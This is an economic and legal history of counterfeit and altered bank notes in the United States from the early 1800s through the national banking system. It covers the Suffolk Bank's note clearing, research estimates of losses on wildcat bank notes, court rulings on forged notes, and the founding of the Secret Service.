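Forgers could reuse the notes of a failed bank, such as the Central Bank of Tennessee. The state legislature repealed its charter early in 1856. *Central Bank of Tennessee (Nashville, TN)* reprints a notice of February 29 in which the cashier announced that the bank was suspending business and asked holders "not to sacrifice" their notes while the directors challenged the repeal. After the bank failed, according to the auction house Spink, criminals bought up its notes. Any town might have a Central Bank, so they often needed to change only the place name. Besides the Hightstown notes, altered examples include a $1 note for Brooklyn showing field hands and a wagon of sugar cane, and a $5 note for Cherry Valley, New York, showing soldiers sheltering behind cotton bales at the Battle of New Orleans.

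The cotton bales did not look out of place on an Alabama note. The Central Bank of Alabama, in Montgomery, issued a genuine $5 note that also showed the Battle of New Orleans, so even a person who remembered the real note could mistake an altered Tennessee note for it. The only difference that a Cincinnati counterfeit detector listed in 1857 was the officers' names.

By March 1860 Peterson's detector in Philadelphia was giving a full page to "Dangerous Alterations." Forgers had altered notes of the Farmers' Bank of Wickford, Rhode Island, to pass as those of nearly every other Farmers' Bank, and notes of the Commercial Bank of Perth Amboy, New Jersey, to pass as those of nearly every Commercial Bank in the country. Some forgers altered the printing plate instead of the paper. One probably hammered out the name of the town on a $5 plate of some Union Bank and engraved "Kinderhook" in its place.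 Notes printed from such a plate had no erasures to reveal when held up to the light.

Forgers got plates in several ways, including from bankruptcy auctions. John S. Dye, the New York publisher, told of a captain who arrived in New York with good recommendations and ordered a plate for the Planters' Bank of Alabama, which did not exist. Engravers at the time let banks take their plates away, so the captain took his to Kentucky and joined a gang of counterfeiters. In St. Louis they had "Alabama" beaten out and "Tennessee" put in, then printed thousands of dollars in notes on the Planters' Bank of Tennessee.

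Engravers themselves came under suspicion, including Waterman Ormsby, who wrote a book on how to stop counterfeiters. Dye assured his audience that only one engraver had ever turned counterfeiter. But Harvard University (2015) cites a *New York Times* report that the Mercantile Agency, a credit-reporting firm, accused Ormsby of engraving plates "for any casual applicant" without asking what they were for, and so of making plates for counterfeiting several banks' notes. The Library Company of Philadelphia states as fact that he worked for counterfeiters.

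### What Dye told his audience

Dye told the story of the captain in an 1856 lecture, for which he had notes painted on a moving canvas ten feet by fourteen. He said that counterfeiters had turned to spurious and altered notes because the workmanship on genuine notes had become so good. He mainly advised people to look at the workmanship, which was generally coarse on a counterfeit. He claimed that the shading of the letters was enough to tell a good note from a bad one in ninety-nine cases out of a hundred.

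The advice was sound for copies, but Dye had to give separate instructions for the altered notes that came next on his canvas. One was a $5 note of the Farmers' and Mechanics' Bank of Hartford, made from the note of a failed bank in Pontiac, Michigan. Rawdon, Wright & Hatch had engraved the original, so the workmanship was excellent, and Dye thought the altered note would deceive everyone "outside of the bank." On a $5 note of the Weybosset Bank in Providence, also made from a Michigan note, the shading around the bank's name looked broken. On a $50 note made from a $1, the place to look was the *s* in "dollars," which the forger had to add. A $20 note made from a $1 had a whitish patch around the new number.

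All these clues were marks of the forger's own work, and a careful forger left fewer of them. Good engraving proved that a skilled firm had made the plate, but not that the bank named on the note had issued it. To know that, the holder had to know what the bank's real notes looked like. By the late 1850s there were more than ten thousand designs, according to the historian Stephen Mihm in Commonplace's *Accept No Imitations*. He quotes the phrenologist George Combe, who wrote in 1841 that knowing the value of the currency had become "a science nearly as extensive and difficult as Entomology or Conchology." People who could not know the designs took an expensive-looking note as a sign of a prosperous bank, so the engraving on an altered note gave them a reason to accept it. Mihm concludes that the most dangerous counterfeit is one that perfectly imitates a safeguard the public thinks nobody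 can imitate. An altered note did not have to imitate the engraving, because it was printed from a genuine plate.

### One pattern, or none alike

In 1810 the Philadelphia engraver Abel Brewster published a pamphlet proposing that all American bank notes share much of their ornament. Holders would then have to learn only one pattern, and Brewster promised that this would give the public a "convenient and infallible test." He accused Perkins, whose plate rested on a similar idea, of infringing his rights. Banks kept choosing their own pictures, and designs did not become uniform until the federal government introduced national ones after 1863.

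Brewster's pattern would have exposed spurious notes, since anyone could have seen that the design was wrong. But it would have done little against altered notes, because if all notes looked alike, a forger could have turned a failed bank's note into any sound bank's note by changing only the name. Uniform designs work best when it hardly matters which bank's name is on the note, but in 1810 it mattered a great deal.

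In 1853 the New York teller proposed a way to detect raised notes. He said tellers caught the worst alterations by associating a bank's pictures with their values. A teller who remembered that a certain bank's $1 note showed a blacksmith would not accept the same picture on a ten. To give everyone a similar check, he wanted engravers to put one prominent object in the picture on every $1 note, two on a $2, three on a $3 and five on a $5. A $10 note would have more than five objects and a $20 more than ten. The picture would also grow with the value until it ran the whole length of a $50 or $100 note. A holder could then count the objects to check the value of a note he had never seen before.

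The teller did not mention that his plan would miss forgers who changed a note's bank instead of its value. A $2 note on a failed Tennessee bank would still show two objects after a forger had altered it to name a New Jersey bank. Counting would also have been reliable only if all banks had joined, because until then a $10 note with one figure on it might be genuine. Some engravers did match pictures to values. For the City Bank of Leavenworth in Kansas Territory, Ormsby drew a man cutting grain once on the $1 note of 1856, twice on the $2 and three times on the $3. He did the same with Cupids for another Kansas bank. Pressly says that Ormsby was far from the first to do so, but it remained each bank's choice rather than the rule the teller had hoped for.

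Ormsby's proposal, in his 1852 book, was the reverse of Brewster's. He blamed the "patch-work" system, in which firms assembled notes from stock dies, and wanted an artist to cover the whole face of each note with one picture and weave the lettering into it. No two banks would share a design. Changing the name would damage the picture, and one bank's note could not pass for another's. But someone unfamiliar with the bank would still not have known which picture to expect, so a spurious note could have fooled him as easily as before. Ormsby also wanted banks to keep their own plates, the custom that had helped Dye's captain. The large engraving firms had stocks of dies to protect and did not change their practice.

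By then forgers had a new way to copy a plate without any skill in engraving. In March 1854 a committee of bankers began to investigate the crystallotype, an early kind of photograph on paper, and had the Boston photographer John Whipple try it on bank notes. The committee found that the process could copy notes well enough to pass at the bank that had issued them, according to *The Suppression of Counterfeiting* (Bankers' Magazine, 1856). Engravers turned to coloured inks because photographs could not yet reproduce colour.

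## Sending notes back to the issuing bank

The bank that had issued a note could check it without studying the engraving. Banks commonly kept a register of their notes' details, as the Bank of the State of Georgia did, and put secret marks on the notes. A teller who compared a returned note with the register would catch most altered and spurious notes, because the forger had to guess many of these details. A close copy of a real note might match an entry, but the bank would notice the duplicate once the real note came in with the same number.

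Returning a note also tested the bank, which had to pay out coin or admit that it could not. The New Orleans merchant with a $100 note on the Bank of Memphis could have learned in one visit to the bank whether the note was genuine and whether the bank was sound. But the journey could cost more than the note was worth, so brokers bought distant notes at a discount and returned them to the issuing banks in bundles.

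Some banks profited when their notes circulated far away, and they fought the brokers who sent the notes back. In Maryland, according to Dillistin, banks sent agents to buy back their own notes below face value, so a bank might pay $97 for a $100 note. In 1841 the state excused its banks from paying specie to brokers. It also charged brokers $3,000 a year for a licence and set a $500 fine for trading without one. A year later it cut the licence fee to $50, because people needed brokers to exchange depreciated notes from other states for reliable money.

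### Clearing notes at par in Boston

The Suffolk Bank of Boston, which opened in 1818, made it cheap to return notes to their issuing banks by handling the notes of all New England in one room. Much of the detail comes from Whitney's *The Suffolk Bank* (1878). Whitney was president of the bank's successor and worked from the bank's records. He takes the bank's side throughout, but also reports its losses and thefts.

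In April 1824 two directors of the Suffolk Bank, John Amory Lowell and William Lawrence, wrote to the other Boston banks about country notes, which were issued by banks outside the city. Boston's banks had more than half the banking capital of New England but only about $300,000 of notes in steady circulation, compared with $7.5 million for the country banks. The directors argued that country notes stayed in circulation because it was so difficult to send them home for specie, not because people trusted country banks more. Seven Boston banks, which the country banks called the "Holy Alliance," put up $300,000, and from May 24 the Suffolk used it to buy country notes and present them for payment.

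The Suffolk soon found that it could do better by clearing the notes than by driving them out. In 1825 it began accepting country notes from the Boston banks at face value, and it offered accounts to the country banks. Each country bank had to leave a permanent deposit that earned no interest. For a bank with a capital of $100,000 or less, the minimum was $2,000, which at 6 per cent meant $120 a year in lost interest. Each bank also had to keep a second balance large enough to cover whatever notes came in, and to collect debts in its own town for the Suffolk without charge.

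Suppose a visitor to Boston spent a $10 note of a Vermont bank. The shopkeeper deposited it in his own bank, which sent it to the Suffolk with the day's other country notes and received credit for the full $10 the following day. The Suffolk's clerks counted the notes, removed fakes and the notes of banks they had orders to refuse, and sorted the rest by bank. They charged the $10 to the Vermont bank's account and kept the note in that bank's bundle, at the Vermont bank's risk, until the bank sent for it. Meanwhile the Vermont bank took in other New England notes from its own customers and sent them to the Suffolk, which also credited them at full value. If $1,000 of the Vermont bank's notes reached Boston and it sent in $900 of other banks' notes, it owed only $100.

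The Suffolk charged accounts weekly at first and daily from 1831. *The United States' Experience with State Bank Notes* (Rolnick, Smith and Weber, 1997), a preliminary draft, reports that nearly 300 banks belonged to the system by 1836, virtually all those in New England. Member banks' notes passed at par throughout the region. The Suffolk handled about $300,000 of country notes a month in the summer of 1824 and $9 million a month by 1841. In 1857 it redeemed $400 million at a cost of $40,000, or 10 cents for every $1,000.

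### What the clerks missed

William Grubb ran the Suffolk's note room from 1824 until his death in 1862. After early losses, the directors raised his pay and in return made him personally liable for every counterfeit, worthless note and shortage in his department. His pay, out of which he hired the clerks, eventually exceeded $30,000 a year.

In 1846 Grubb handed over for destruction the $2,442 in bad notes that the directors had charged to him since 1836. Of this, $1,107 was in counterfeits, $221 in altered notes and $72 in notes with forged signatures. Most of the rest was in notes of failed banks. The room was then redeeming roughly $100 million a year, so forgeries cost it about $1.40 for every million dollars redeemed. The share of fakes in circulation was higher, because shopkeepers and the banks that sent in the notes had already removed many, and Grubb's clerks rejected others on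 sight. Still, it is hard to see how so few could have slipped through if anything like a third of New England's notes had been false.

Most of the fakes that the bank-note reporters described were altered notes, yet copies cost Grubb five times as much as altered notes did. This is probably because his clerks saw the genuine notes of every New England bank each day, so they would have noticed an altered note with the wrong picture for its bank but not a good copy.

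### The power to send notes home

Country banks liked to overdraw their accounts at the Suffolk because this let them keep more notes in circulation. The Suffolk earned interest on the overdrafts and held the banks' own notes as security. When money grew scarce, it could threaten to send a messenger to demand coin if a debtor didn't pay within days. It sent such warnings to 44 banks, which owed it a total of $664,000, in April 1836 and to 103 banks in December 1841. It refused accounts to new banks unless it thought their notes were safe for the public to accept. Financial History (2019) quotes a remark that a New England bank became known as insolvent when the Suffolk refused its notes, not when the bank refused them at its own counter.

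Smaller banks called this arbitrary and the system an unjust monopoly. In 1832 the Bank of Rutland, in Vermont, objected to paying "an exorbitant price" for having its notes counted. The Suffolk's cashier replied that the Vermont bank was free to redeem its notes at its own counter. The deposit, he wrote, paid for the right to exchange the notes of every other New England bank at par. Turning some of those notes into specie cost the Suffolk 1.5 per cent, and it then held $18,005 of notes on a Rhode Island bank that had just failed.

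Other banks resisted more actively. In 1852 the Suffolk sent a messenger to South Royalston, Vermont, with $10,000 of the local bank's notes, and the bank had the notes seized and the messenger arrested. Maine law gave banks some days' grace before they had to pay, and the Veazie Bank of Bangor used the time to collect funds in Boston. It had a friendly broker convert the funds into checks on the Suffolk, used the checks to draw coin from the Suffolk, and then redeemed its notes with that coin.

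The critics were right that the business was profitable. From 1845 to 1855 the Suffolk's half-yearly dividends averaged 4.7 per cent, compared with 3.75 per cent at other Boston banks and at the country banks of Massachusetts. Rolnick and colleagues suspect that the state helped to protect the business. Vermont gave members a tax advantage in 1842, and a Massachusetts law of 1843 forbade banks to pay out one another's notes, which encouraged them to send the notes to the Suffolk. In 1836 a group trying to found a rival failed to get a charter. Rolnick and colleagues also credit the system with a real saving, since one bank now watched the others and each noteholder no longer had to. The Suffolk supervised its own staff less well, and in 1852 its bookkeeper and a teller fled after stealing $214,518, most of which they had lost speculating in shares.

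The Bank of Mutual Redemption, a rival owned by the country banks, finally opened in 1858 and paid interest on deposits. About half the banks in New England moved to it, and the Suffolk closed its regular clearing business that November. The Suffolk's directors recorded that the right to send notes home for specie could not be given up "without destroying its efficacy," and that opponents had used this right to turn the public against the bank. No other region had achieved anything comparable. The Metropolitan Bank of New York began redeeming country notes in 1851, but they never passed at par there.

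### How much wildcat notes cost

Outside New England, noteholders depended on the brokers, the discounts and, in states with free banking laws, the bonds that banks had deposited. Earlier historians judged that these protections had failed. Bray Hammond, an influential historian of American banking, thought that people in states that prohibited banking "were better off than the people of Michigan, Wisconsin, Indiana, and Illinois" (quoted in Dwyer). Jay Cooke, the banker who sold the Union's war bonds, estimated that Americans lost $50 million a year on bank notes of all kinds.

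Rockoff (1974), in *The Free Banking Era*, added up losses on the notes of free banks, state by state, choosing the higher figure where he had to make adjustments. Losses through 1860 totalled $1,851,900, including $1,000,000 in Michigan, $394,700 in New York and $227,900 in Indiana. Rockoff noted that 2 per cent inflation would have cost holders more than that in 1860 alone. His total does not refute Cooke's estimate, which also covers chartered banks. The damage was substantial in Michigan, where wildcat notes amounted to about 11 per cent of the state's annual income in 1840, if one takes the bank commissioners' figure at face value. The real loss was probably lower, because many people had accepted the notes at a discount.

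Rockoff traced wildcat banking to state rules on the bonds that backed banknotes. If a state let a banker issue $100 of notes against bonds that had cost him $90, he could put the notes into circulation, abandon the bank and keep $10. Minnesota accepted railroad bonds at 95 per cent of face value when they were almost worthless, because marking them down would have looked like repudiating its own debt. States that valued bonds strictly, such as Ohio and Louisiana, had few or no losses. Michigan had no wildcats under the stricter law it passed in 1857, but this is weak evidence because hardly anyone opened a bank under that law.

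The rules also weakened redemption as a check on banks. Since all holders of a failed free bank's notes shared equally in the sale of its bonds, each was better off letting someone else travel to a remote bank, be refused specie and report it. In Michigan, noteholders could not test the wildcat banks of 1837 this way at all, because the banks opened while the state had suspended the duty to pay specie. Most of these banks lasted six months or less.

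Wildcats could also do harm by making people reluctant to hold bank money. Rockoff compared 27 states in 1860 and found that those with a history of wildcat banking held $6.55 less of it per free person, after he allowed for wealth and the size of towns. The gap was of borderline statistical significance. He valued the loss as

L = (M₁ − M₂) × [C(1 − r) + ½D].

M₁ is the amount of money people would hold if banks were sound, M₂ the amount they held when wildcat banks were operating, C the interest they gave up by holding money, r the share of notes and deposits banks kept in coin, and D the yearly loss people expected from wildcat notes. With C, r and D all set at 10 per cent, a figure Rockoff thought too high, the loss is 6.55 × (0.09 + 0.05), or 92 cents per person. He stressed that the method was imprecise. Because it compares states, it leaves out any cost that having many different notes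 imposed on the whole country.

Rolnick and Weber (1982), in *The Free Banking Era*, went through the records of individual free banks in four states and also found that the usual picture of chaos did not hold up. With Smith they later extended the method to chartered banks. For each year they worked out the final value of a note picked at random:

average value = Σ(Nᵢ × pᵢ) ÷ ΣNᵢ,

where Nᵢ is the quantity of notes that bank i had in circulation and pᵢ is what holders eventually received per dollar. In New York the average never fell below 99 cents. In Wisconsin it dropped to 88 cents in 1861, and in Indiana it was 92 cents in 1853. The notes of chartered banks were not always safer, since the lowest averages were 85 cents in Massachusetts and 78 cents in Maine. Of the 1,108 banks in the six states studied, 461 had closed before 1861, and closing banks were about twice as likely to redeem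 their notes at par as not. When they did not, holders lost a great deal. The average loss was about 25 cents on the dollar in New York, 56 cents in Massachusetts and 70 cents in Maine.

These averages apply to people who kept their notes until the final payment. A labourer who needed to buy food the week his bank closed had to take whatever a broker offered. Economopoulos (1988), in *Illinois Free Banking Experience*, also pointed out that Rolnick and Weber's original study covered only four of the ten states where free banking was active and left out Illinois, which had more free banks than any state but New York. He noted that they attributed the losses that did occur to a sharp fall in the price of the assets that banks held. Both this explanation and Rockoff's place the weakness in the bonds, but Rockoff thought the laws had invited fraud, whereas on Rolnick and Weber's account many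 of the bankers who failed had been caught by falling bond prices.

### Did holders watch new banks more closely?

Gorton (1996), in *Reputation Formation in Early Bank Note Markets*, tested whether people accepted new banks' notes on the same terms as those of older banks. He studied banks that first issued notes between 1838 and 1860. He expected their notes to sell at a larger discount than those of otherwise identical banks with a track record, and the extra discount to shrink as a new bank kept redeeming its notes.

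An earlier version of the study, *Reputation Formation in Early Bank Debt Markets*, reports the same price pattern. The extra discount on a new bank's notes gave people a reason to send them back. To use invented figures, suppose a broker could buy $100 of an established bank's notes for $99 and $100 of a new bank's notes for $97, and that returning either bundle cost $1. He would break even on the first bundle and make $2 on the second, so brokers would test the new bank sooner and more often. As news travelled faster by railroad and telegraph, the discounts became more accurate. Gorton (2013), in *The Development of Opacity in U.S. Banking*, describes the higher discount as a reward for anyone who checked on a new bank.

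The prices come from Van Court's Philadelphia reporter, which covered 3,089 banks. Gorton's earlier paper, *The Enforceability of Private Money Contracts, Market Efficiency, and Technological Change* (1991), used old travellers' guides to work out how long the trip from Philadelphia to each place took and what it cost. Travel explained only part of the discounts, and the rest reflected the risk that a bank would fail. Gorton concluded that wildcat banking could not have been systematic.

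Prices can show that sending back a new bank's notes was profitable, but not how many notes people sent back. These are also Philadelphia prices for notes from all over the country. Bodenhorn found that few notes travelled as far as 200 miles, and thinks economists may need new models of how the market priced them. The Philadelphia price of a distant Illinois bank's notes may have been based on very few sales.

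None of these studies measures what people lost to forgers. Rolnick and Weber's averages are based on the notes each bank reported issuing, which did not include forgeries. Rockoff's total covers only failed banks, but forged notes on healthy banks were worthless too. Gorton's discounts are the prices of genuine notes. The reporters' lists don't measure these losses either, because they accumulated old entries. When Rockoff compared two issues from the same publisher, dated November 1843 and December 1846, more than 90 per cent of the failed or fraudulent banks in the later one had already appeared in the earlier. Publishers kept old entries because someone with a hoard of worthless notes might try to pass them again. Losses to forgery could therefore have been heavy even though the figures for wildcat losses are low, and nobody has a comparable total for forgery.

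### Who kept the loss on a forged note

A person who paid a debt in forged notes, even innocently, generally had to replace them if the creditor complained in time. The payer could then claim from whoever had given him the notes, and so on back towards the forger. The law was different when the notes reached the bank whose name they carried and the bank failed to notice the forgery.

In 1820 the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court decided *President of the Gloucester Bank v. President of the Salem Bank*. The Salem cashier had handed his Gloucester counterpart a bundle of Gloucester notes outside banking hours and told him they were good. On February 11 the Gloucester cashier counted them and put them in the vault. At about the same time, the bank learned that someone was forging its notes and closed its doors in alarm. Yet it did not question the bundle until February 26 or disown the notes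 until March 31. It sued to recover its money and lost. Chief Justice Parker wrote that the bank could have recovered if it had examined the notes the next morning and returned them at once, but that by staying silent for fifteen days it had adopted them as its own. He reasoned that if banks could reject notes weeks later, nobody would feel safe handling them, and earlier holders would by then be hard to trace.

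The companion case, the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court's *President of the Salem Bank v. President of the Gloucester Bank*, had the opposite result. Thieves had taken unfinished notes, already signed by the cashier, from the Gloucester Bank, and someone had forged the president's signature on them. When the Salem Bank presented these notes, the Gloucester directors hesitated and seemed to think them genuine, but did not pay. Salem bore the loss. Its lawyers argued that Gloucester had been careless with the sheets, but the court held that the sheets were waste paper until someone committed a forgery. The results differed because Gloucester had accepted the notes in the first case.

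The Supreme Court applied the same idea in 1825. The Bank of the State of Georgia had accepted 98 of its own notes that had been raised, and so credited the Savannah branch of the Bank of the United States with $6,210 too much. In the opinion, which Justia reproduces, Justice Joseph Story explained why the issuer should bear the loss. The issuer profited from having its notes circulate as money, and the public relied on it to protect them. It could also check the notes against its register and private marks, which the holder could not do. Story saw no reason to put the loss on an innocent holder when the issuer, though also innocent, could have known the truth.

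Story's rule was stricter than Parker's. Parker would have excused a bank that examined the notes promptly and sent them back. Story mentioned Georgia's nineteen-day delay but relied mainly on its acceptance of the notes. He cited with approval a case in which a bank discovered a forged check within hours of crediting it and still had to pay. He also held that the holder need not prove that the delay had harmed him, since he might have lost the chance to find the person who gave him the notes.

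These rulings gave issuers a strong reason to look closely. Unlike a shopkeeper, an issuer that missed a fake could not pass it on, so δ, the chance in Quercioli and Smith's model that the mistake comes to light, is 1. The issuer's check was also cheaper. Suppose that looking up a note in the register cost 1 cent and caught 95 per cent of fakes, and that 2 per cent of the notes coming in were false. Checking would then save more than it cost on any note worth more than 53 cents, which included every note the bank had issued. The shopkeeper in the earlier example broke even at $12.50.

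Holders had a reason to send notes home quickly, because the risk passed to the issuer once it credited the notes without objection. The rules also gave an issuer that doubted a note a reason to stall, as Gloucester had done with the notes it refused. Courts later also considered the conduct of the person presenting the paper. In *First Nat. Bank of Danvers v. First Nat. Bank of Salem*, a Massachusetts dispute over a forged check, the court said that a holder could keep the money only if his own carelessness had not put the paying bank off its guard.

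None of this helped an ordinary person whose note the issuer refused. He had to find whoever had paid him with it, and a shopkeeper rarely knew which customer had brought in a particular $5 note. Banks that dealt in large bundles knew who had sent them. The Savannah branch had received the altered Georgia notes from the Planters' and Merchants' Bank of Huntsville, Alabama, and in March 1819 it told that bank to expect to make them good if the branch lost in court. The Huntsville directors replied in May that they would accept the court's decision.

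## National bank notes and the Secret Service after 1863

When the Civil War began in April 1861, a shopkeeper who took an unfamiliar note could consult a printed list, a broker or, in New England, the banks that cleared notes at face value in Boston. He still had to judge both the note and the bank that issued it. Between 1862 and 1866 Congress passed laws that made most of this work unnecessary, mainly to raise money for the war.

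### Greenbacks

In July 1861 Congress let the Treasury issue up to $50 million of "demand notes," which holders could exchange for coin at its offices in Philadelphia, New York or Boston. The government needed its gold for the war and stopped paying it out on December 28. In February 1862 Congress authorised $150 million of United States Notes, which carried no promise of coin. People called them greenbacks because of their design. According to Weber's companion to his study of state bank notes, they were legal tender, so creditors had to accept them, and the government took them for every tax except import duties.

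No private bank stood behind a greenback, so its holder had to judge only whether the note was genuine, not whether a distant banker would pay. Greenbacks did lose value against gold, and the exchange rate changed daily until January 1, 1879, when the Treasury began redeeming them in gold at the pre-war rate. But the loss was the same for every holder, and people could calculate it without a list of banks.

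### Why Congress turned to the banks

State banks went on issuing their own notes beside the greenbacks. In December 1862 Abraham Lincoln proposed a new kind of bank whose notes federal officers would prepare, uniform in appearance and security. He told Congress this would "protect labor against the evils of a vicious currency." In January he gave borrowing as the main reason. The banks would have to pledge federal bonds before they could issue notes, so they would buy bonds at a time when the government badly needed buyers.

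Senator John Sherman of Ohio, who spoke for the plan in February 1863, argued that a nation's credit had never been enough to sustain paper money and that private owners needed a stake in it as well. This was his reason for not simply printing more greenbacks, which would have saved the Treasury the interest on its bonds. He also read out a London *Times* article that compared the American states to "so many foreign nations" that took one another's notes only at a discount. A. K. Shepard, another supporter of a national currency, complained in 1864 of 1,600 issuing banks and discounts of up to 40 per cent.

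Shepard was about right on the number of banks, but a 40 per cent discount was extreme. The English traveller whom Dillistin quotes met discounts of 10 to 40 per cent in 1817, on the notes of unchartered or disreputable banks. A sound bank's notes usually lost far less. Lincoln and Sherman, too, complained mainly about discounts and failed banks. They promised sound notes, and the details of the law added protection against forgery.

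### How a national bank issued a note

Congress passed the National Currency Act in February 1863 and replaced it with the fuller National Bank Act on June 3, 1864. The 1863 act put a new Treasury official, the Comptroller of the Currency, in charge of the national banking system. The first Comptroller was Hugh McCulloch, president of the Bank of Indiana. According to the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, he had come to Washington to fight the bill as a threat to state banks. He then redrafted many of its provisions and helped design the notes.

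A national bank with $100,000 of capital could buy $100,000 of federal bonds, deposit them with the Comptroller and receive $90,000 of notes to lend. It then earned interest on up to $190,000 of assets, less the greenbacks or coin it kept for redemption, and paid a tax of 1 per cent a year on its notes. This removed the profit that wildcat bankers had made by disappearing, since a national banker who disappeared left behind $100 of bonds for every $90 of notes.

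The bonds helped make a note sound, but bond prices could fall, as they had before the war. When they did, the Comptroller could demand more bonds. If a bank failed, the Treasury paid its noteholders at once and in full, then recovered the money afterwards. It could sell the bonds, it had first claim on the bank's other assets, and shareholders could lose as much again as they had invested. Under the earlier free banking laws, noteholders had instead shared whatever the bonds fetched. Of the 10,472 national banks organised by January 1914, 513 failed, and the Treasury lost nothing on their notes. In most years national banks failed about as often as state banks had before the war, so the guarantee, rather than better banking, kept noteholders safe.

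The law also required every national bank to accept other national banks' notes at face value from anyone who owed it money, so a borrower could repay a loan from an Ohio national bank with a Vermont national bank's notes. The Treasury accepted the notes at face value for most taxes. Both rules helped keep notes from trading at a discount, because a holder could always find someone who had to accept them at face value.

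Whether a note was genuine depended on its design and printing. The Comptroller had to have plates engraved "in the best manner to guard against counterfeiting and fraudulent alterations." Notes of each denomination had the same basic design at every bank, except for the bank's name and a few details. Abel Brewster had proposed something similar in 1810. Forgers faced five to fifteen years of hard labour.

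Three private companies at first engraved the plates for national bank notes and did the main printing, according to *Paper Money of the US*, a collectors' catalogue. The Treasury added its seal and the serial numbers in Washington, so a sheet stolen from the printer was unfinished. In March 1875 Congress ordered distinctive paper for the notes, and that September a federal bureau began printing the faces. *Amendments To The Law* lists an 1877 act on the yearly examination of plates. These rules closed the route John S. Dye's captain had used to get his plate.

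### The tax on state bank notes

Bankers showed little interest at first. Only 179 national banks were open at the start of 1864 and 676 a year later. University of Groningen's *National Banking Acts of 1863 and 1864* reports that the public hoarded the new notes. People who had both a sound national note and a doubtful state note spent the state one, so the worse money kept circulating.

On March 3, 1865, Congress imposed a 10 per cent tax on state bank notes that any bank paid out after July 1, 1866, a date it later moved to August 1. A state bank that lent $10,000 of its notes for a year at 6 per cent would earn $600 and owe $1,000 in tax. Many state banks became national banks before the deadline, and by January 1866 there were 1,614 national banks. State bank notes in circulation fell from $143 million in 1865 to $4 million in 1867, according to Federal Reserve History's *National Banking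 Acts of 1863 and 1864*.

The tax removed the notes whose genuineness and soundness holders had to question, but it did not make any note more genuine or sounder. Weber thinks that without the tax, state banks would probably have kept issuing notes, and the country would not have had a uniform currency.

Congress created the national banking system to help pay for the Civil War, but it came too late to do so and was mainly useful in peacetime. *The National Banking Act* counts only 584 national banks in November 1864, five months before the main Confederate army surrendered, and concludes that the system provided neither a uniform currency nor a market for bonds during the war.

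### The Secret Service

Forgers copied the federal notes too. Before 1865 the Treasury relied on federal marshals to pursue counterfeiters across the country, according to the U.S. Marshals Service. A forged state note had cheated its holder and embarrassed one private bank, but a forged greenback imitated the government's own money. The National Archives' *Follow the money* (2013) describes this as a direct threat to federal sovereignty, and says it led the government to seriously consider, for the first time, a national police force that could work across state lines.

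The Treasury set up the Secret Service in July 1865. Its first chief, William P. Wood, had been a detective and bodyguard and had run a prison in Washington, according to the American Numismatic Society's *The Beginnings of the Secret Service*. The service made more than 200 arrests in its first year, according to WETA's *When the Secret Service Was Only Interested in Money* (2020). *The Secret Service of the United States*, an article written while Hiram Whitley was chief, describes a branch office in every important commercial city, each under a chief operative who worked only on his own district. Unlike local sheriffs, the service's operatives had reason to follow gangs that printed notes in one state and passed them in another.

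According to the same article, forgers were copying national bank notes soon after they appeared, and poorer people suffered most. A poor man who took a counterfeit $5 note might lose several days' wages, and he had less chance than a bank clerk to learn what a genuine one looked like.

The service's annual reports give its own figures for its work. The newspaper article *Frauds Against Uncle Sam* reports that the service seized $305,508 of counterfeit money in one year, mostly in "flash notes," imitations that could pass for money at a glance. The chief believed that counterfeiters still held about $100,000, roughly a third as much as the service had seized. But he was guessing, and a low guess would make his service look good.

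Counts of new kinds of counterfeit are harder to distort, but they vary widely from year to year. In the year to June 1901 the service recorded only four new counterfeit notes, one of them dangerous. Three years later it reported 25 new counterfeits in a year and had arrested the makers and passers of 18 of them. Under the state banks, the bankers Gwynne and Day had estimated that ten new altered or spurious notes appeared each week.

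### Getting rid of the discounts

The laws of 1863 and 1864 did not end discounts at once, because a bank that took in other banks' notes had no cheap way to turn them into greenbacks. Those notes did not count towards the reserve a national bank had to keep against its deposits. The bank could pay them out to its customers or pay to send each one back to its issuer.

In 1864 national bank notes piled up in New York and fell below par there, according to Selgin and White's *Monetary Reform and the Redemption of National Bank Notes, 1863–1913* (1994). The notes held par in Chicago, where the national banks had agreed in April to accept them all at face value. Selgin and White argue that a rule of the New York clearing house, the association through which the city's banks settled their accounts, reflected what it cost the banks to get rid of unwanted notes. They reject an older view that the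 rule was arbitrary and caused the discount. In 1874 James Buell, the president of a New York national bank, testified that city banks refused the notes for deposit when they became "redundant."

The law required banks to accept one another's notes from borrowers but not from depositors. Otherwise, a depositor could have handed over $1,000 of another bank's notes and immediately withdrawn $1,000 in greenbacks. The bank would then have redeemed notes it hadn't issued, and every bank would have been tempted to issue as many notes as it could and leave the others to redeem them.

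Notes that nobody returned to the issuing bank also wore out. The *Report of the Comptroller of the Currency* for 1870 records that banks had returned $30.6 million of worn and mutilated notes for burning since the system began, more than half of it in the past year. Comptroller Hiland Hulburd wanted a central redemption agency in New York, owned by the banks. He also wanted every national bank to stamp "counterfeit" on any fake it recognised, so that the person who presented it could not try again elsewhere.

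In June 1874 Congress set up an agency in the Treasury to redeem national bank notes. Each national bank deposited greenbacks equal to 5 per cent of its notes in circulation, so a bank with $90,000 of notes deposited $4,500. The deposit still counted towards the bank's reserve. Any bank could send in $1,000 of unsorted notes and receive $1,000 in greenbacks. Clerks then sorted the notes by issuer. When they had redeemed $500 of one bank's notes, the Treasury told that bank to replenish its deposit, sent it the notes still fit for use and destroyed the rest. The act required each bank's notes to carry its charter number to speed the sorting, as Numismatic News' *Original Series charter number over seal varieties* explains.

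Congress charged the issuing banks for transport and sorting in proportion to the notes that came back. Weber thinks this was essential, because a sender who had to pay would have passed the cost on as a discount. The Suffolk Bank had also charged the issuers. Most notes came in through Treasury offices in big cities, where city banks delivered bundles for themselves and for country banks. Weber accepts historians' general view that after 1874 national bank notes passed at par with one another and with greenbacks.

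According to Selgin and White, critics continued to complain despite the agency, until the Federal Reserve Act of 1913, that the system failed to take surplus notes out of circulation when trade was slack.

### What was left for the reporters

Once notes passed at par, merchants no longer had to look up discounts, but they still needed to know about fakes. The front page of *Mendelson's National Bank Note Reporter and Financial Gazette* for January 1, 1870 advertised a list of counterfeit greenbacks inside, and a few such publications stayed in print for years.

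In the early 1880s the Treasury secretary, Charles Folger, put one of these publications, the *Government Counterfeit Detector*, under the supervision of the Secret Service. It was a monthly that cost $3 a year and described forged coins, silver certificates and stolen federal bonds as well as notes. It carried the name Dye, very probably that of the John S. Dye whom the cashier of the Litchfield Bank had listed among the publishers he paid. An issue of *Dye's Government Counterfeit Detector* lists fakes of every national bank note from $1 to $100 and claims readers in every state and throughout Canada.

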